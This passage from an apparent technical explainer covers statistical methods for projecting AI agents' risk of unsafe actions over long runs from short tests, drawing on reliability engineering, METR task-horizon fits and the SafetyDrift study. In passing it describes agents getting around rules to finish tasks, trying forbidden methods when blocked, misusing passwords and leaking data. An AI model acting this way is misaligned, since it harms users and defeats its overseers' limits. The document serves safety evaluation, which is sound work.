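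Barlow and Proschan proved that if a tester assumes a constant hazard and stops the test before every unit has failed, the usual estimate of average lifetime is too high when the hazard rises and too low when it falls. The misleading results that Zelen and Dannemiller had found for Weibull lifetimes were an instance of this general pattern.

When the hazard rises, assuming it is constant overestimates the risk for runs shorter than the test. With k = 1.5, the risk over the first ten steps in the example is about 0.04%, but a constant hazard gives 0.1%. A developer who assumed a constant hazard would be too cautious about ten-step runs and far too optimistic about 5,000-step runs of the same agent. Barlow and Proschan found a similar reversal in product testing. When the hazard rises, a test that assumes a constant hazard is too lenient if the requirement is for average life, but it protects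 the buyer if the requirement is for the age by which only a small share of units may fail.

The 39% limit does not account for uncertainty in H(50). At the top of the 95% interval for H(50), the limit is 69%. The limit also depends on the hazard after step 50. A larger test could show that the average hazard was falling up to step 50, but not that it would keep falling. For example, the average could start to rise at step 400 if the agent's software condenses its history there and drops a safety rule.

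### Hamilton's fits and Ord's change of view

The most discussed estimates of k for AI agents come from METR's data on task success, which Ord had used to propose a constant hazard. In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) argued that constant hazards are implausible. People's risk of death, for example, falls after infancy and rises again in old age. Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's results and found k below 1 for every model and for humans. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

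Hamilton interpreted the low human value as a sign of better error correction. On this reading, people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas AI models continue to make random errors. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. Hamilton warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the data were limited and the fit estimated two correlated parameters for each model.

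Ord accepted the main result on 4 February 2026 and abandoned the constant-hazard model. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull model includes the constant hazard as a special case and can always fit at least as well. Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled him because it had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A low, human-like k would have explained this, but its estimated k was similar to that of other models. Ord suspected that the data for any one model were too noisy.

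The change matters most far from the 50% horizon. On tasks ten times as long as that horizon, a constant hazard implies a success rate of 0.1%, compared with 6% for k = 0.6 and 20% for the human value of 0.37. On short tasks, however, the lower values of k imply lower success rates. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes with a constant hazard, but only about twelve seconds with k = 0.6.

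Hamilton's values, like Ord's half-life, describe failure at a task, so it would be a mistake to put them straight into the projection rule for unsafe actions. An agent can fail by giving up without doing anything unsafe, and it may count as successful if it gets around a rule to finish its work. In all the unsafe completions that Shen and colleagues counted, the agent finished the task.

The time axis is still human task time, and METR's data don't record the step at which a failed attempt went wrong. Each part of the curve comes from a different set of tasks, and Hamilton notes that the longer tasks tend to be harder, so length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate. As Zhao argues, the curve therefore can't establish that the hazard falls within a task, so the value k = 0.6 in the running example is only an illustration.

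Even for task failure, the evidence for a falling hazard is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which studies agents that make business decisions, measures reliability per step of the agent's own work and concludes that the hazard accelerates. It advises developers to plan for less reliability than a constant hazard implies, whereas Hamilton's fits suggest more for long tasks.

### A rival curve: the log-logistic

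METR itself uses another curve, the log-logistic. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines with length. The corresponding cumulative hazard is H(t) = ln(1 + (t/h)ᵝ). While the risk is small, this is almost the same as (t/h)ᵝ, a Weibull cumulative hazard with shape β. For very long tasks it grows only with the logarithm of t, which is slower than any power. The log-logistic hazard falls throughout if β is 1 or less. If β is above 1, it rises to a peak and then falls.

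Hamilton compared the two curves on 14 AI models, and each curve fitted better for seven of them. An overall score slightly favoured the log-logistic. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR researcher fitted each curve without one family of similar tasks, then used it to predict the results for that family. The Weibull and the standard log-logistic did about equally well.

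Yet the two curves differ widely at high reliability. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is about 20 times longer under the log-logistic than under the Weibull. To match the data where success rates are between about 20% and 80%, the Weibull needs a gentler slope, so its failure rate shrinks more slowly as tasks get shorter. The size of the gap depends on the fit. If the curves had the same 50% horizon and the same steepness there, with k = 0.6, their 99% horizons would differ by a factor of only about five.

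Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible before looking at the data, but he considered the 99% horizon very uncertain. More data on easy tasks would help, though Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR's suite has about 230. None of those tasks takes a human more than 30 hours, so the data also barely constrain the curve for long tasks.

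Because there is so little data on long tasks, results on short tasks can change the estimates for long ones. METR's researcher changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes. The occasional failures on easy tasks had forced the log-logistic curve to decline gently, which implies more success on long tasks. A projection from short test episodes has the same weakness, because anything in those episodes that affects the estimated shape also changes the prediction for long runs.

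In the running example, the choice between the two curves matters less than the shape. METR's data are richest near a 50% success rate, and it is hard to work back from there to rare failures. The agent test starts with rare events, where the two curves nearly coincide, and projects forward. If both curves pass through H(50) = 0.005, a shape of 0.6 gives a risk over 5,000 steps of 7.4% with the log-logistic and 7.6% with the Weibull, and a shape of 1 gives 33% and 39%. The gap is wider for a shape of 1.5, at 83% and 99%, because the log-logistic hazard peaks at about step 1,100 and then falls.

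## How uncertainty about the shape grows with distance

A small error in k becomes a large error in a long projection. With an extrapolation ratio of 100, the projection rule multiplies H(50) by 100ᵏ, so raising k by 0.15 doubles the predicted cumulative hazard. The developer in the running example has only five unsafe actions to estimate k from.

### Estimating the shape from five event times

The information about k comes from when the unsafe actions occur. They cluster near the start of an episode if the hazard falls over time and near the cut-off if it rises.

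Suppose that unsafe actions are rare, so nearly all episodes are still running at every step of the test. Among the episodes that have an event by step τ, the share that have it by step t is then H(t)/H(τ), which the Weibull model sets at (t/τ)ᵏ. If we work out (t/τ)ᵏ for each event, the results should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm of an evenly spread number follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Here that negative logarithm is k ln(τ/t), so ln(τ/t) has a mean of 1/k. Averaging ln(τ/t) over the d observed events gives an estimate of 1/k, and turning it upside down gives an estimate of k:

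k̂ = d / Σ ln(τ/tᵢ)

*Objective Bayesian Inference for Repairable System Subject to Competing Risks* (Pollo, Tomazella and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula for the maximum-likelihood estimate when a machine breaks down repeatedly, as a sugarcane harvester does. The model allows many failures per machine, whereas only the first counts in an agent's episode. In HBK's *Practical Methods for Analyzing the Reliability of Repairable Systems*, the reliability engineer Larry Crow explains that if each repair only gets the machine running again, the hazard of the first failure and the rate of later ones follow the same curve. When only five episodes in 1,000 have an event, second events would be too rare to affect the estimate.

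In the running example, the unsafe actions came at steps 5, 13, 23, 33 and 44. The values of ln(50/t) are 2.30, 1.35, 0.78, 0.42 and 0.13, which add up to about 4.97, so k̂ is 5/4.97, or 1.01.

The interval around this estimate comes from the same reasoning. Each k ln(τ/t) is exponential with a mean of 1, and doubling the sum of d such values gives a chi-square distribution with 2d degrees of freedom, a standard distribution with published tables. The sum equals dk/k̂, so

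2dk/k̂ follows a chi-square distribution with 2d degrees of freedom

ReliaWiki's *Confidence Bounds for Repairable Systems Analysis* credits the resulting limits to Crow and applies them to many machines observed in parallel, a setup with the same form as many test episodes. Five events give ten degrees of freedom, and 95% of the chi-squared distribution then lies between 3.25 and 20.48. Multiplying both numbers by k̂/10 gives a 95% interval for k from 0.33 to 2.06.

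The test results are therefore compatible with both a hazard that falls steeply and one that rises in proportion to the number of steps. If H(50) is exactly 0.005, the lower limit for k gives H(5,000) = 0.023, a risk of about 2%. The upper limit gives H(5,000) = 66, which makes an unsafe action almost certain. The best estimate of k gives a risk of 40%, almost the same as the constant-hazard model. That model's interval was narrower, from 15% to 69%, because the model assumed k = 1.

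The earliest event, the unsafe action at step 5, has a large influence on the estimate because it supplies nearly half of the 4.97. If it had come at step 1, k̂ would be 0.76 and the projected risk over 5,000 steps would be 15%. At step 10, they would be 1.17 and 66%. An agent that happened to read one more file before breaking the rule could shift the forecast that much.

### One error for the level and one for the shape

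Taking logarithms of the projection rule separates the two things that the developer has to estimate:

ln H(T) = ln H(τ) + k ln r

The first term is the *level*, the cumulative hazard reached by the end of the test. Its estimate depends on how many events occurred. Because this count is roughly Poisson, the logarithm of the estimated level has a variance of about 1/d. The second term is the shape multiplied by the distance. The estimate of k has a variance of about k²/d, and multiplying k by ln r multiplies its variance by (ln r)². Adding the two gives

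variance of the log of projected H(T) ≈ (1 + (k ln r)²) / d

Simple addition works because the two errors are independent. Pollo and colleagues show that when the level is defined as the expected number of events in the observation window, the likelihood splits into one factor for the level and another for the shape. The number of events provides no information about where in the window they fall.

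This would not work with the Weibull scale s. If H(50) is 0.005, s is about 340,000 steps for k = 0.6 and 1,700 steps for k = 1.5, so any error in k also causes an error in s. For similar reasons, *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues, 2022) recommends replacing the scale with a quantity that lies within the data.

For k = 1 and r = 100, ln r is 4.6 and its square is 21.2. The variance is then 22.2/d. Uncertainty about the shape accounts for 95% of it, so knowing H(50) exactly would barely improve the projection.

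An additive error in ln H multiplies H by a factor. With five events, the standard deviation of ln H(5,000) is about 2.1, so the 95% range extends from the estimate divided by 62 to the estimate multiplied by 62. This range differs somewhat from the chi-square one because the variance formula is an approximation that works best with many events. The next table gives the factor for other distances, again with k = 1.

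| Target length | Ratio r | 95% error factor for H(T) with 5 events | Events needed for a factor of 2 | 50-step episodes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 steps | 1 | 2.4 | 8 | 1,600 |
| 500 steps | 10 | 9 | 51 | 10,200 |
| 5,000 steps | 100 | 62 | 178 | 35,600 |
| 50,000 steps | 1,000 | 454 | 390 | 78,000 |

Past a ratio of 10, each tenfold increase in length multiplies the error factor by about seven. All these figures assume that a single Weibull curve holds from the first step to the last. JMP's *Weibull Analysis*, a guide from a statistical software company, plots a Weibull and a lognormal curve that nearly coincide over the observed failures but separate beyond them. The error factors don't account for this kind of difference between models.

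### What precision costs

To bring the 95% range down to a factor of two either way, 1.96 standard deviations must equal ln 2. Solving for the number of events gives a simple rule:

events needed ≈ 8 × (1 + (k ln r)²)

For k = 1 and r = 100, the developer needs 178 events but has five. At the observed rate of five per 1,000 episodes, collecting 178 would take about 35,600 episodes, or 1.8 million steps. If the developer knew that the hazard was constant, eight events would be enough, so the other 170 are needed only because k is unknown. Longer episodes would reduce that extra number by making r smaller.

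A tenfold projection is much cheaper, at 51 events or about 10,200 episodes, though it reaches only step 500.

A factor of two is a loose target. If the estimate of H(5,000) were 0.5, the range would be 0.25 to 1, which corresponds to a risk between 22% and 63%.

The number of events needed also depends on the unknown shape. It is about 70 if k is 0.6 and about 390 if k is 1.5, so risk is hardest to project for agents that become more dangerous as they work. Safer agents also take more episodes to test. If the rate of unsafe actions were ten times lower, the developer would need ten times as many episodes to collect the same number of events.

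It takes far fewer events to tell whether the hazard is rising or falling. If k̂ were 0.6, twelve events would be enough to put the upper 95% limit for k below 1. The developer could then say that the hazard was falling within the first 50 steps, but not that it would keep falling.

### Bias and lopsided intervals

With few events, k̂ tends to be too high. The formula divides by a sum of logarithms, and an unusually small sum raises k̂ by more than an equally unusual large sum lowers it. With d events, k̂ averages d/(d − 1) times the true k, which is 25% too high for five events.

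Pollo and colleagues checked this with a million simulated data sets for each of several cases. The average estimate was 24% above the true shape when about six events were expected, and 57% above when fewer than three were expected. Multiplying each estimate by (d − 1)/d removed almost all of the bias.

In the running example, this correction lowers k̂ from 1.01 to 0.80 and the projected risk from 40% to 18%. The 18% is a biased estimate, because H(T) depends on 100ᵏ, and an estimate of k that is right on average does not give an estimate of 100ᵏ that is right on average. A developer could instead choose the correction that makes the estimate of k equally likely to be too high or too low. If H(50) is known, the estimate of H(T) then has the same property. This second correction gives a k̂ of 0.94 and a risk of 32%. All three risk estimates come from the same five events, and there are reasonable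 arguments for each.

The usual approximate interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, also does badly here. For k it gives 0.12 to 1.89, compared with 0.33 to 2.06 from the chi-square distribution. With five events, the true k lies above the symmetric interval 4.3% of the time and below it only 0.05% of the time. Nearly all the misses are therefore cases in which the hazard rises faster than the interval's upper limit implies, even though the total miss rate of about 4.4% is acceptable for a 95% interval.

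For a 5,000-step run, the choice between the symmetric and chi-square intervals makes little difference to the upper limit on the risk, which is close to 100% either way. For a 500-step run, the upper limit is 32% with the symmetric interval and 44% with the chi-square interval.

Correcting the bias and then adding a symmetric interval gives less reliable intervals. In simulations by Pollo and colleagues, these intervals contained the true shape 87% of the time with about six expected events and 79% of the time with fewer than three. Their Bayesian intervals, which have the same endpoints as the chi-square intervals when there is a single kind of failure, contained it 95% of the time in both cases.

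### No unsafe actions and an unknown shape

The probability that all 1,000 episodes reach step 50 safely is exp(−1,000 × H(50)), which depends on k only through H(50). Every shape with the same H(50) makes a clean test equally likely, so a clean test gives no information about whether the hazard rises or falls.

The rule of three still limits the level, at H(50) ≤ 0.003. The projection rule turns this into an upper limit on H(T) of 0.003 × rᵏ, which depends on a k that the developer has to supply:

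| Assumed k | Upper limit on H(5,000) | Upper limit on risk | Clean episodes needed to limit the risk to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 26% | 30,000 |
| 2 | 30 | nearly 100% | 3 million |

Without some maximum value for k, there is no upper limit below 100%, however large the clean test.

One or two unsafe actions are too few to estimate k well. With a single event, the upper end of the 95% interval for k is about 146 times the lower end. When Tian and colleagues simulated tests with only two failures and tried to fit a Weibull model without outside information, their software often returned enormous or infinite values. With three failures, this happened only rarely.

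### Borrowing a shape from similar products

Engineers often face the same problem with very reliable parts, and one remedy is to fix the shape k at a value estimated from similar products. In 1985, Nelson showed how to calculate estimates and confidence limits with k fixed. He recommended this method when the data contain few or no failures and k can be estimated from similar data. Engineers call it *Weibayes*, although it does not require any Bayesian calculation.

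If the shape k is known, measuring time as tᵏ makes the hazard constant, so the developer can divide the number of events by the total exposure as before. A 50-step episode then counts as 50ᵏ units and a 5,000-step run as 5,000ᵏ. Only the level of the hazard remains uncertain, and a Poisson interval covers it.

Reliability Analytics' *Weibull Prediction of Future Failures*, a page describing an online calculator, gives an industrial example. Of 20,000 items, 8 have failed by the end of year 3, and the user wants to know how many more will fail by year 10. With an assumed shape of 3.3, the calculator predicts 413 more failures, with limits of 206 and 753. The user also enters 3.0 and 3.6 as the ends of a plausible range for the shape. By the projection rule, these would give roughly 290 and 590 more failures. That uncertainty is tolerable, but the extrapolation ratio is only 3.3 (10 years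 divided by 3). At a ratio of 100, predictions from the two ends of the same range would differ sixteenfold.

Applying the method to the agent test gives a separate interval for each assumed shape:

| Assumed k | 95% interval for the risk over 5,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 2.5% to 17% |
| 1 | 15% to 69% |
| 1.5 | 80% to nearly 100% |

The first and last intervals are far apart, though each looks informative on its own, and the value of k that decides between them comes from outside the test. The test results can't be used to correct a bad choice, because all three values of k are well inside the range consistent with the five events, 0.33 to 2.06. A developer who publishes only one row would be hiding most of the uncertainty. Entering a range of shapes, as the calculator's user does, at least shows how much the interval depends on the borrowed value.

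### Putting a prior on the shape

The other common remedy is to give k a probability distribution, called a *prior*, that describes what the developer believed about k before the test. The developer then updates it with the test data. This allows for uncertainty about k while ruling out values that nobody finds plausible.

Tian and colleagues give an example of how a prior on the shape can narrow a prediction. Six bearing cages in aircraft engines had fractured, and another 1,697 were still working after various lengths of service. The design required that no more than 10% fail by 8,000 hours. Without outside information about the shape, the 95% interval for the share that would fail by then ran from 3% to over 99.9%. With a prior that put almost all its weight on values of k between 1.5 and 3, the interval ran from 15% to 92%, which was enough to conclude that the design had missed its target.

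In another case, 3 of 1,940 rocket motors had failed at launch, and the US Navy wanted to know what fraction would fail at an age of 20 years. With a very weak prior on the shape k, the interval for that fraction ran from 0.7% to 98%. A prior that put k mostly between 1 and 5 narrowed the interval to between 0.8% and 16%.

In both examples, the prior supplied the part of the answer that mattered for the decision. The Navy's upper limit fell from 98% to 16% without any additional launches. Such a drop is reasonable if the prior rests on good evidence. The engineers believed that repeated heating and cooling was weakening the bond between the propellant and the casing, a form of wear that implies a shape k above 1. They also had field experience with metal and other materials, for which a shape above 5 is unusual, whereas the data alone had suggested 8.1.

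For the agent test, one convenient prior acts like extra unsafe actions at times the developer already knows. Suppose earlier work justified a prior centred near k = 1 and equivalent to ten such events, which is twice as much information about the shape as the test provides. The 95% range for k narrows from 0.33–2.06 to 0.56–1.57. With H(50) fixed at 0.005, the risk over 5,000 steps then lies between 6% and 99.9%. Even a fairly strong prior leaves the risk very uncertain because 5,000 steps is so far beyond 50. To estimate H(5,000) to within a factor of two, the developer would have to know k to within about 0.15 either way.

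If the developer chooses a prior for k separately from the level, a clean test does not change that prior, so all the information about the shape comes from the developer. Tian and colleagues cite a warning from the literature on expert judgement that people tend to underestimate their uncertainty, and suggest asking experts for a 99% range and treating it as a 95% range.

### What counts as a similar agent

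The engineers' evidence was about how a part fails and what it is made of. A bearing that cracks from metal fatigue resembles other bearings that crack from metal fatigue, even if another company made them. The equivalent for a new AI model is less clear.

A shape borrowed from the same developer's previous model, the obvious source, may not fit a new model, which is often tested because it behaves differently in long runs. The shape from a less persistent predecessor might not have predicted the failures that OpenAI saw in its long-running model. Training can also remove the unsafe actions that earlier tests revealed, so those that remain may have other causes and a different shape.

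Whether two models break rules for the same reason is a better guide to whether they have a similar shape than whether they share a name. If both break rules mainly because they lose track of early instructions, and both run in software that condenses their history in the same way, there is some reason to expect a similar shape. The comparison would also have to use the same definition of an unsafe action, the same kind of tasks and the same measure of run length.

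Unsafe actions with different causes may need separate shapes. Pollo and colleagues note that when two kinds of failure have different shapes, their combined rate does not follow a power law. Suppose that 0.004 of the agent's H(50) comes from misusing passwords early in the run, with k = 0.6, and 0.001 comes from forgetting instructions, with k = 1.5. A typical test would find four cases of password misuse and one of forgotten instructions. Treating them as one kind of failure would give a k of about 0.7 and a projected risk of 11%. The true risk is 65%, nearly all of it from forgotten instructions. Separating the causes would fix the error in principle, but the developer would have only one event from which to estimate the shape for forgotten instructions.

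Borrowing a precise k from an earlier model is also possible only if its developer recorded the times of many unsafe actions, preferably in runs as long as the one to be predicted. Hamilton's values of k, about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, describe task failure. Even if they applied to unsafe actions, they would put the 5,000-step risk anywhere between 8% and 27%.

### Lower bounds that assume no shape

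Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) do not use the Weibull model. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, they ask how many times a language model can respond to a given prompt before it produces an unsafe response, such as a toxic one. For each new prompt, they calculate a number of responses that should all be safe with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

The method first trains a statistical model to predict, from the text of a prompt, how many responses it will take to get an unsafe one. These predictions may be poor, so the method uses a separate set of prompts to adjust them into lower bounds that the real number falls below no more than 10% of the time. Many of these prompts would need more responses than it is practical to generate. The method therefore draws responses for a random selection of prompts, stopping each at a limit fixed beforehand,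 and gives more weight to the prompts that were less likely to be selected. It sets the selection probabilities to minimise the average weight for a given budget, so the result depends less on luck.

The guarantee requires the new prompts to come from the same source as the old ones, and it includes an allowance for error that shrinks as the number of prompts grows. It holds for any hazard shape, even if the predictions are inaccurate or successive responses depend on each other.

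Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 prompts, which are sentence openings designed to measure toxicity. They generated about 30 million completions with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and used an automatic classifier to label the toxic ones. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget they tried. That rate is an average over all prompts and is not guaranteed for a group chosen because its bounds look especially safe. Any mistakes by the classifier also affect the results.

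This study measures time by the number of repeated responses to one prompt, whereas in a deployment run each action changes what the agent faces next. A thousand safe answers to the same question are therefore more like a thousand short episodes than one episode of a thousand steps. Since the guarantee allows for dependence, one could apply the same idea to agents by replacing prompts with tasks and responses with steps.

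That would still not let the developer set a bound of 5,000 steps from tests that all stop at step 50. The method caps its bounds at a maximum number of responses, and some tests must be allowed to run as far as the bound they support. It weights each observation by one divided by the chance that the test could have run that far, and for step 5,000 that would mean dividing by zero.

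## Piecewise and state-based hazards

A Weibull hazard changes smoothly and in only one direction, but an agent's hazard might jump at a particular moment, such as when the agent first gains access to a live database. A *piecewise hazard* allows for this by dividing the run into stretches and giving each one its own constant hazard. If the run spends n₁ steps in a stretch with hazard h₁, n₂ steps in a stretch with hazard h₂ and so on, the cumulative hazard is

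H(T) = h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + …

and the risk is 1 − exp(−H(T)) as before. The hazard can rise, fall and rise again, because its value in one stretch places no limit on its value in the next.

### A separate rate for each stretch

Since the hazard is constant within a stretch, the best estimate of it is again events divided by exposure, counting only the events and steps in that stretch. Suppose the developer in the running example divides the test into steps 1–10, 11–25 and 26–50. The episode with an unsafe action at step 13 contributes ten steps to the first stretch, three steps and the event to the second, and nothing to the third.

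| Stretch | Episodes entering | Unsafe actions | Exposure (steps) | Hazard per step | Added to H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 1,000 | 1 | 9,995 | 0.000100 | 0.00100 |
| 11–25 | 999 | 2 | 14,971 | 0.000134 | 0.00200 |
| 26–50 | 997 | 2 | 24,902 | 0.000080 | 0.00201 |

The hazard seems to rise and then fall, but chance could easily explain the differences. The observed counts of 1, 2 and 2 unsafe actions are about as close as whole numbers can get to the 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5 expected under a constant hazard.

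The usual way to project a piecewise hazard is to assume the last rate continues. Over the remaining 4,950 steps this adds 0.398, so H(5,000) is 0.403 and the risk is 33%, compared with 39% under a constant hazard. The forecast is lower only because the last stretch had two unsafe actions instead of the 2.5 expected under a constant hazard.

This forecast is very uncertain because it depends almost entirely on two events. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.22, which gives a risk between 5% and 76%. The constant-hazard model gave a narrower interval, 15% to 69%, because it used all five events. Here the other three hardly matter, since they affect only the estimates for the first 25 steps.

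Medical statisticians know this weakness well because they often have to project survival curves past the end of a clinical trial. *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 21* (Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) covers such projections for NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. It warns that the last stretch alone determines the projection, even though it often contains few patients and few deaths, and that the boundaries between stretches can be arbitrary and can strongly influence the result.

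In the running example, the projected risk depends strongly on where the last stretch begins. If it began at step 44, it would contain one unsafe action in 6,966 steps, and the projected risk would be 51%. If it began one step later, it would contain none, and the projected risk would be 0.5%, although the rule of three would still put the upper limit at 92%. Nobody would choose such a short stretch on purpose, but a developer who picks boundaries after seeing the data may make a similar choice without noticing.

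A plot of ln H(t) against ln t can help locate real breaks. A Weibull hazard gives a straight line with slope k (1 if the hazard is constant), and a bend suggests that the hazard's pattern over time has changed. Latimer (2011), in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 14*, shows a trial in which the line bends at about week 5, but notes that the bend may be partly an artefact because patients were checked only every six weeks. With five events, the plot for the agent test would have only five points, too few to show a bend reliably.

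### Stretches that no episode reached

For any interval after step 50, the estimate is zero events divided by zero steps, which is undefined. The rule of three gives no upper limit either, because it would divide 3 by zero steps. The 33% forecast therefore depends on the assumption that the hazard doesn't change after the test ends. The next table shows what happens if it does.

| Hazard after step 50 | Risk over 5,000 steps |
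| --- | --- |
| Stays at 0.00008 | 33% |
| Falls tenfold at step 500 | 7% |
| Rises tenfold at step 500 | 97% |
| Rises tenfold at step 4,500 | 53% |

The test results are equally probable in all four cases, so no measure of a model's fit to the test data can distinguish them.

For this reason, Latimer considers piecewise models useful for describing hazards that vary during a trial but less useful for projecting them. He suggests attaching a different curve, such as a Weibull, beyond the data. In the running example, that would bring back the problem of estimating k. The piecewise model at least makes the assumption easy to see and change. A developer can enter a possible break, as in the table, and see how much it would matter.

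### Where the hazard might jump

One plausible break to look for in advance is the point at which the model's context fills up. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes software that summarises or discards earlier material between steps to fit a long task into a short context, at some risk to correctness. If a summary leaves out a safety rule, the hazard could jump at the next step. Shen and colleagues' results on rules buried in long conversations make this more plausible.

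A blocked action could also cause a jump. While the permitted method works, the agent has little reason to try a forbidden one. When the system denies the agent access to a file, the hazard may rise sharply and then fall again if the agent finds another permitted method. A new subtask can have a similar effect by changing what the agent can do. For example, a coding agent can do much more damage once it moves from writing a program to installing it on a live server.

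Each of these breaks is tied to an event that may come at a different step in every run. If the context fills somewhere between steps 300 and 700, depending on how much the agent writes, the hazard jumps within each run, but its average over many runs climbs gradually. Dividing runs into stretches such as "before the first summary" and "after the first summary" would capture the jump better than dividing them by step number. The estimate for each stretch would still be unsafe actions divided by exposure.

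If the developer knows about a break in advance, a short test can include it. For example, the developer could set the software to summarise the agent's history after step 20. A thousand 50-step episodes would then provide about 30,000 steps after a summary. If the hazard stayed at 0.00008, those steps would produce an expected 2.4 unsafe actions, compared with about 24 if it rose tenfold. That many steps is enough to detect a large effect of summarising, although it provides almost no information about step 4,000.

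The early summary has to resemble a real one, though. Summarizing 20 steps loses less information than summarizing 400, so the test could miss the effect. Starting episodes from the saved history of a long run would be more realistic. Testing one summary may also not show what happens after many. If the context filled every 400 steps, a 5,000-step run would go through twelve summaries, and a rule kept in the first could be lost in the ninth.

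### When the hazard depends on what the agent has done

State-based models replace the step count with a description of the agent's situation. They list *states*, such as "has read the passwords" and "has not read the passwords", and give each one its own chance of an unsafe action at the next step. They also give the chance of moving from one state to another. The overall hazard is the average of the states' hazards, weighted by the share of still-safe runs in each state.

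This average can change even if the hazard in each state is constant. Suppose an agent has a hazard of 0.00006 until it reads a file of passwords and 0.0016 afterwards. At each step, it has a 0.001 chance of reading the file. The overall hazard starts at 0.00006 and rises to 0.00013 by step 50, when about 5% of the runs that are still safe have read the file. By step 2,000, 55% have read it and the overall hazard is 0.0009. The risk is 0.5% by step 50, as in the running example, but 99% by step 5,000.

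A developer who recorded only the times of the unsafe actions would have little chance of foreseeing this rise. One who also recorded in which episodes the agent had read the file could project it, because the short test contains some information about both states. But a thousand 50-step episodes would include only about 1,200 steps in the dangerous state, with about two unsafe actions, so they would provide little information about that state. The developer would also have to know which states matter, and assume that their hazards and the chances of moving between them stay the same throughout the run.

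The simplest state-based model is a *first-order Markov chain*, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there or how long it has been there.

### Five risk levels in SafetyDrift

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) fitted such a chain to real agent behaviour. They ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, several times each, and collected 357 traces of 2 to 25 steps. After every step, they assigned the agent to one of five levels: Safe, Mild, Elevated, Critical or Violated. The level depended on the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. For example, an agent that has read a password is at Elevated. If it then runs code, it moves to Critical, and if it makes an irreversible network request, it moves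 to Violated.

They used 285 of the traces to estimate the chance of each move at the next step:

| Current level | Stays at this level | Moves to a higher level without a violation | Moves to Violated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Mild | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Elevated | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 93% | – | 7% |

The share of traces with a violation depended heavily on the type of task. All 100 traces of research and communication tasks contained a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling traces. Only 4 of the 90 system administration traces and 2 of the 67 code-debugging traces did.

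The highest rates may be overestimates, because the labels were based on which tools the agent used, not on what it wrote. An agent that read customer records, removed everything private and emailed a harmless summary could still count as having leaked data. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks, many of which involve sending something.

They also conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows from how they defined the states. An agent never returns to a lower level, and from every other level it has some chance of moving closer to Violated, the only level it can't leave. For example, an agent at Critical has a 93% chance of staying there at each step and otherwise moves to Violated. Its chance of still being at Critical after n steps is 0.93ⁿ, which is 3% after 50 steps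 and approaches zero as n grows.

The chain has no state for finishing the task. If an agent at Critical also had a 12% chance of finishing at each step (1/8.3, since the traces averaged 8.3 steps), its chance of ever committing a violation would be 7/(7 + 12), or 37%, by Bouke's formula for competing endings. The omission matters even within 50 steps, where the published transition probabilities give an agent that starts at Safe a risk of about 98%, although 48% of the actual traces ended without a violation.

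Dhodapkar and Pishori also tested the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one, and rejected it (p < 0.001). They predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time from the current level alone, 81.6% when they added the previous level, and 83.6% when they added the one before that. They kept the simpler model because they wanted a fast alarm to warn of violations a few steps ahead. On 72 traces set aside for testing, it caught 36 of 38 violations and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe traces. A version that also used the previous level did exactly as well.

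That is a good reason to keep the simple model for the alarm, but its lack of memory matters much more in a long projection. If agents that have spent 20 steps at Critical without a violation are less dangerous than agents that have just arrived, then 7% is too high for the later steps and the formula 0.93ⁿ is wrong. The mix of tasks could produce this pattern. Across all tasks, an agent at Mild was more likely to commit a violation within five steps (46%) than an agent at Critical (30%), because Mild occurred disproportionately in communication tasks.

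In response to the worry about their "eventually" result, Dhodapkar and Pishori argue that real agents finish their tasks and stop, so the useful figure is the chance of a violation within the expected length of the task. They forecast at most ten steps ahead. The chance of a violation within five steps was 85% from Mild in communication tasks, but below 5% from any level in system administration and debugging. These forecasts stay within the range of the data, whereas a forecast for 5,000 steps would cover a run 200 times as long as the longest trace.

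### How well medical projections have done

Medical researchers can sometimes wait for long-term results and compare them with earlier projections. Their projections usually extend the data by a smaller factor than the one in the running example. *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data* reports that NICE's cancer appraisals extrapolated from an average of 2.9 years of evidence on how well a treatment worked to 25.2 years. That is an extrapolation ratio of about 9, compared with 100 for the agent.

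Latimer's guidance, which supports NICE's work but isn't formal policy, recommends comparing several models. It cautions that a good fit to the trial data isn't evidence that a model is accurate after the trial ends, so projections beyond that point need support from longer studies, patient registries, biology or expert opinion. Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 26*, explain how to collect expert opinion when suitable data are lacking.

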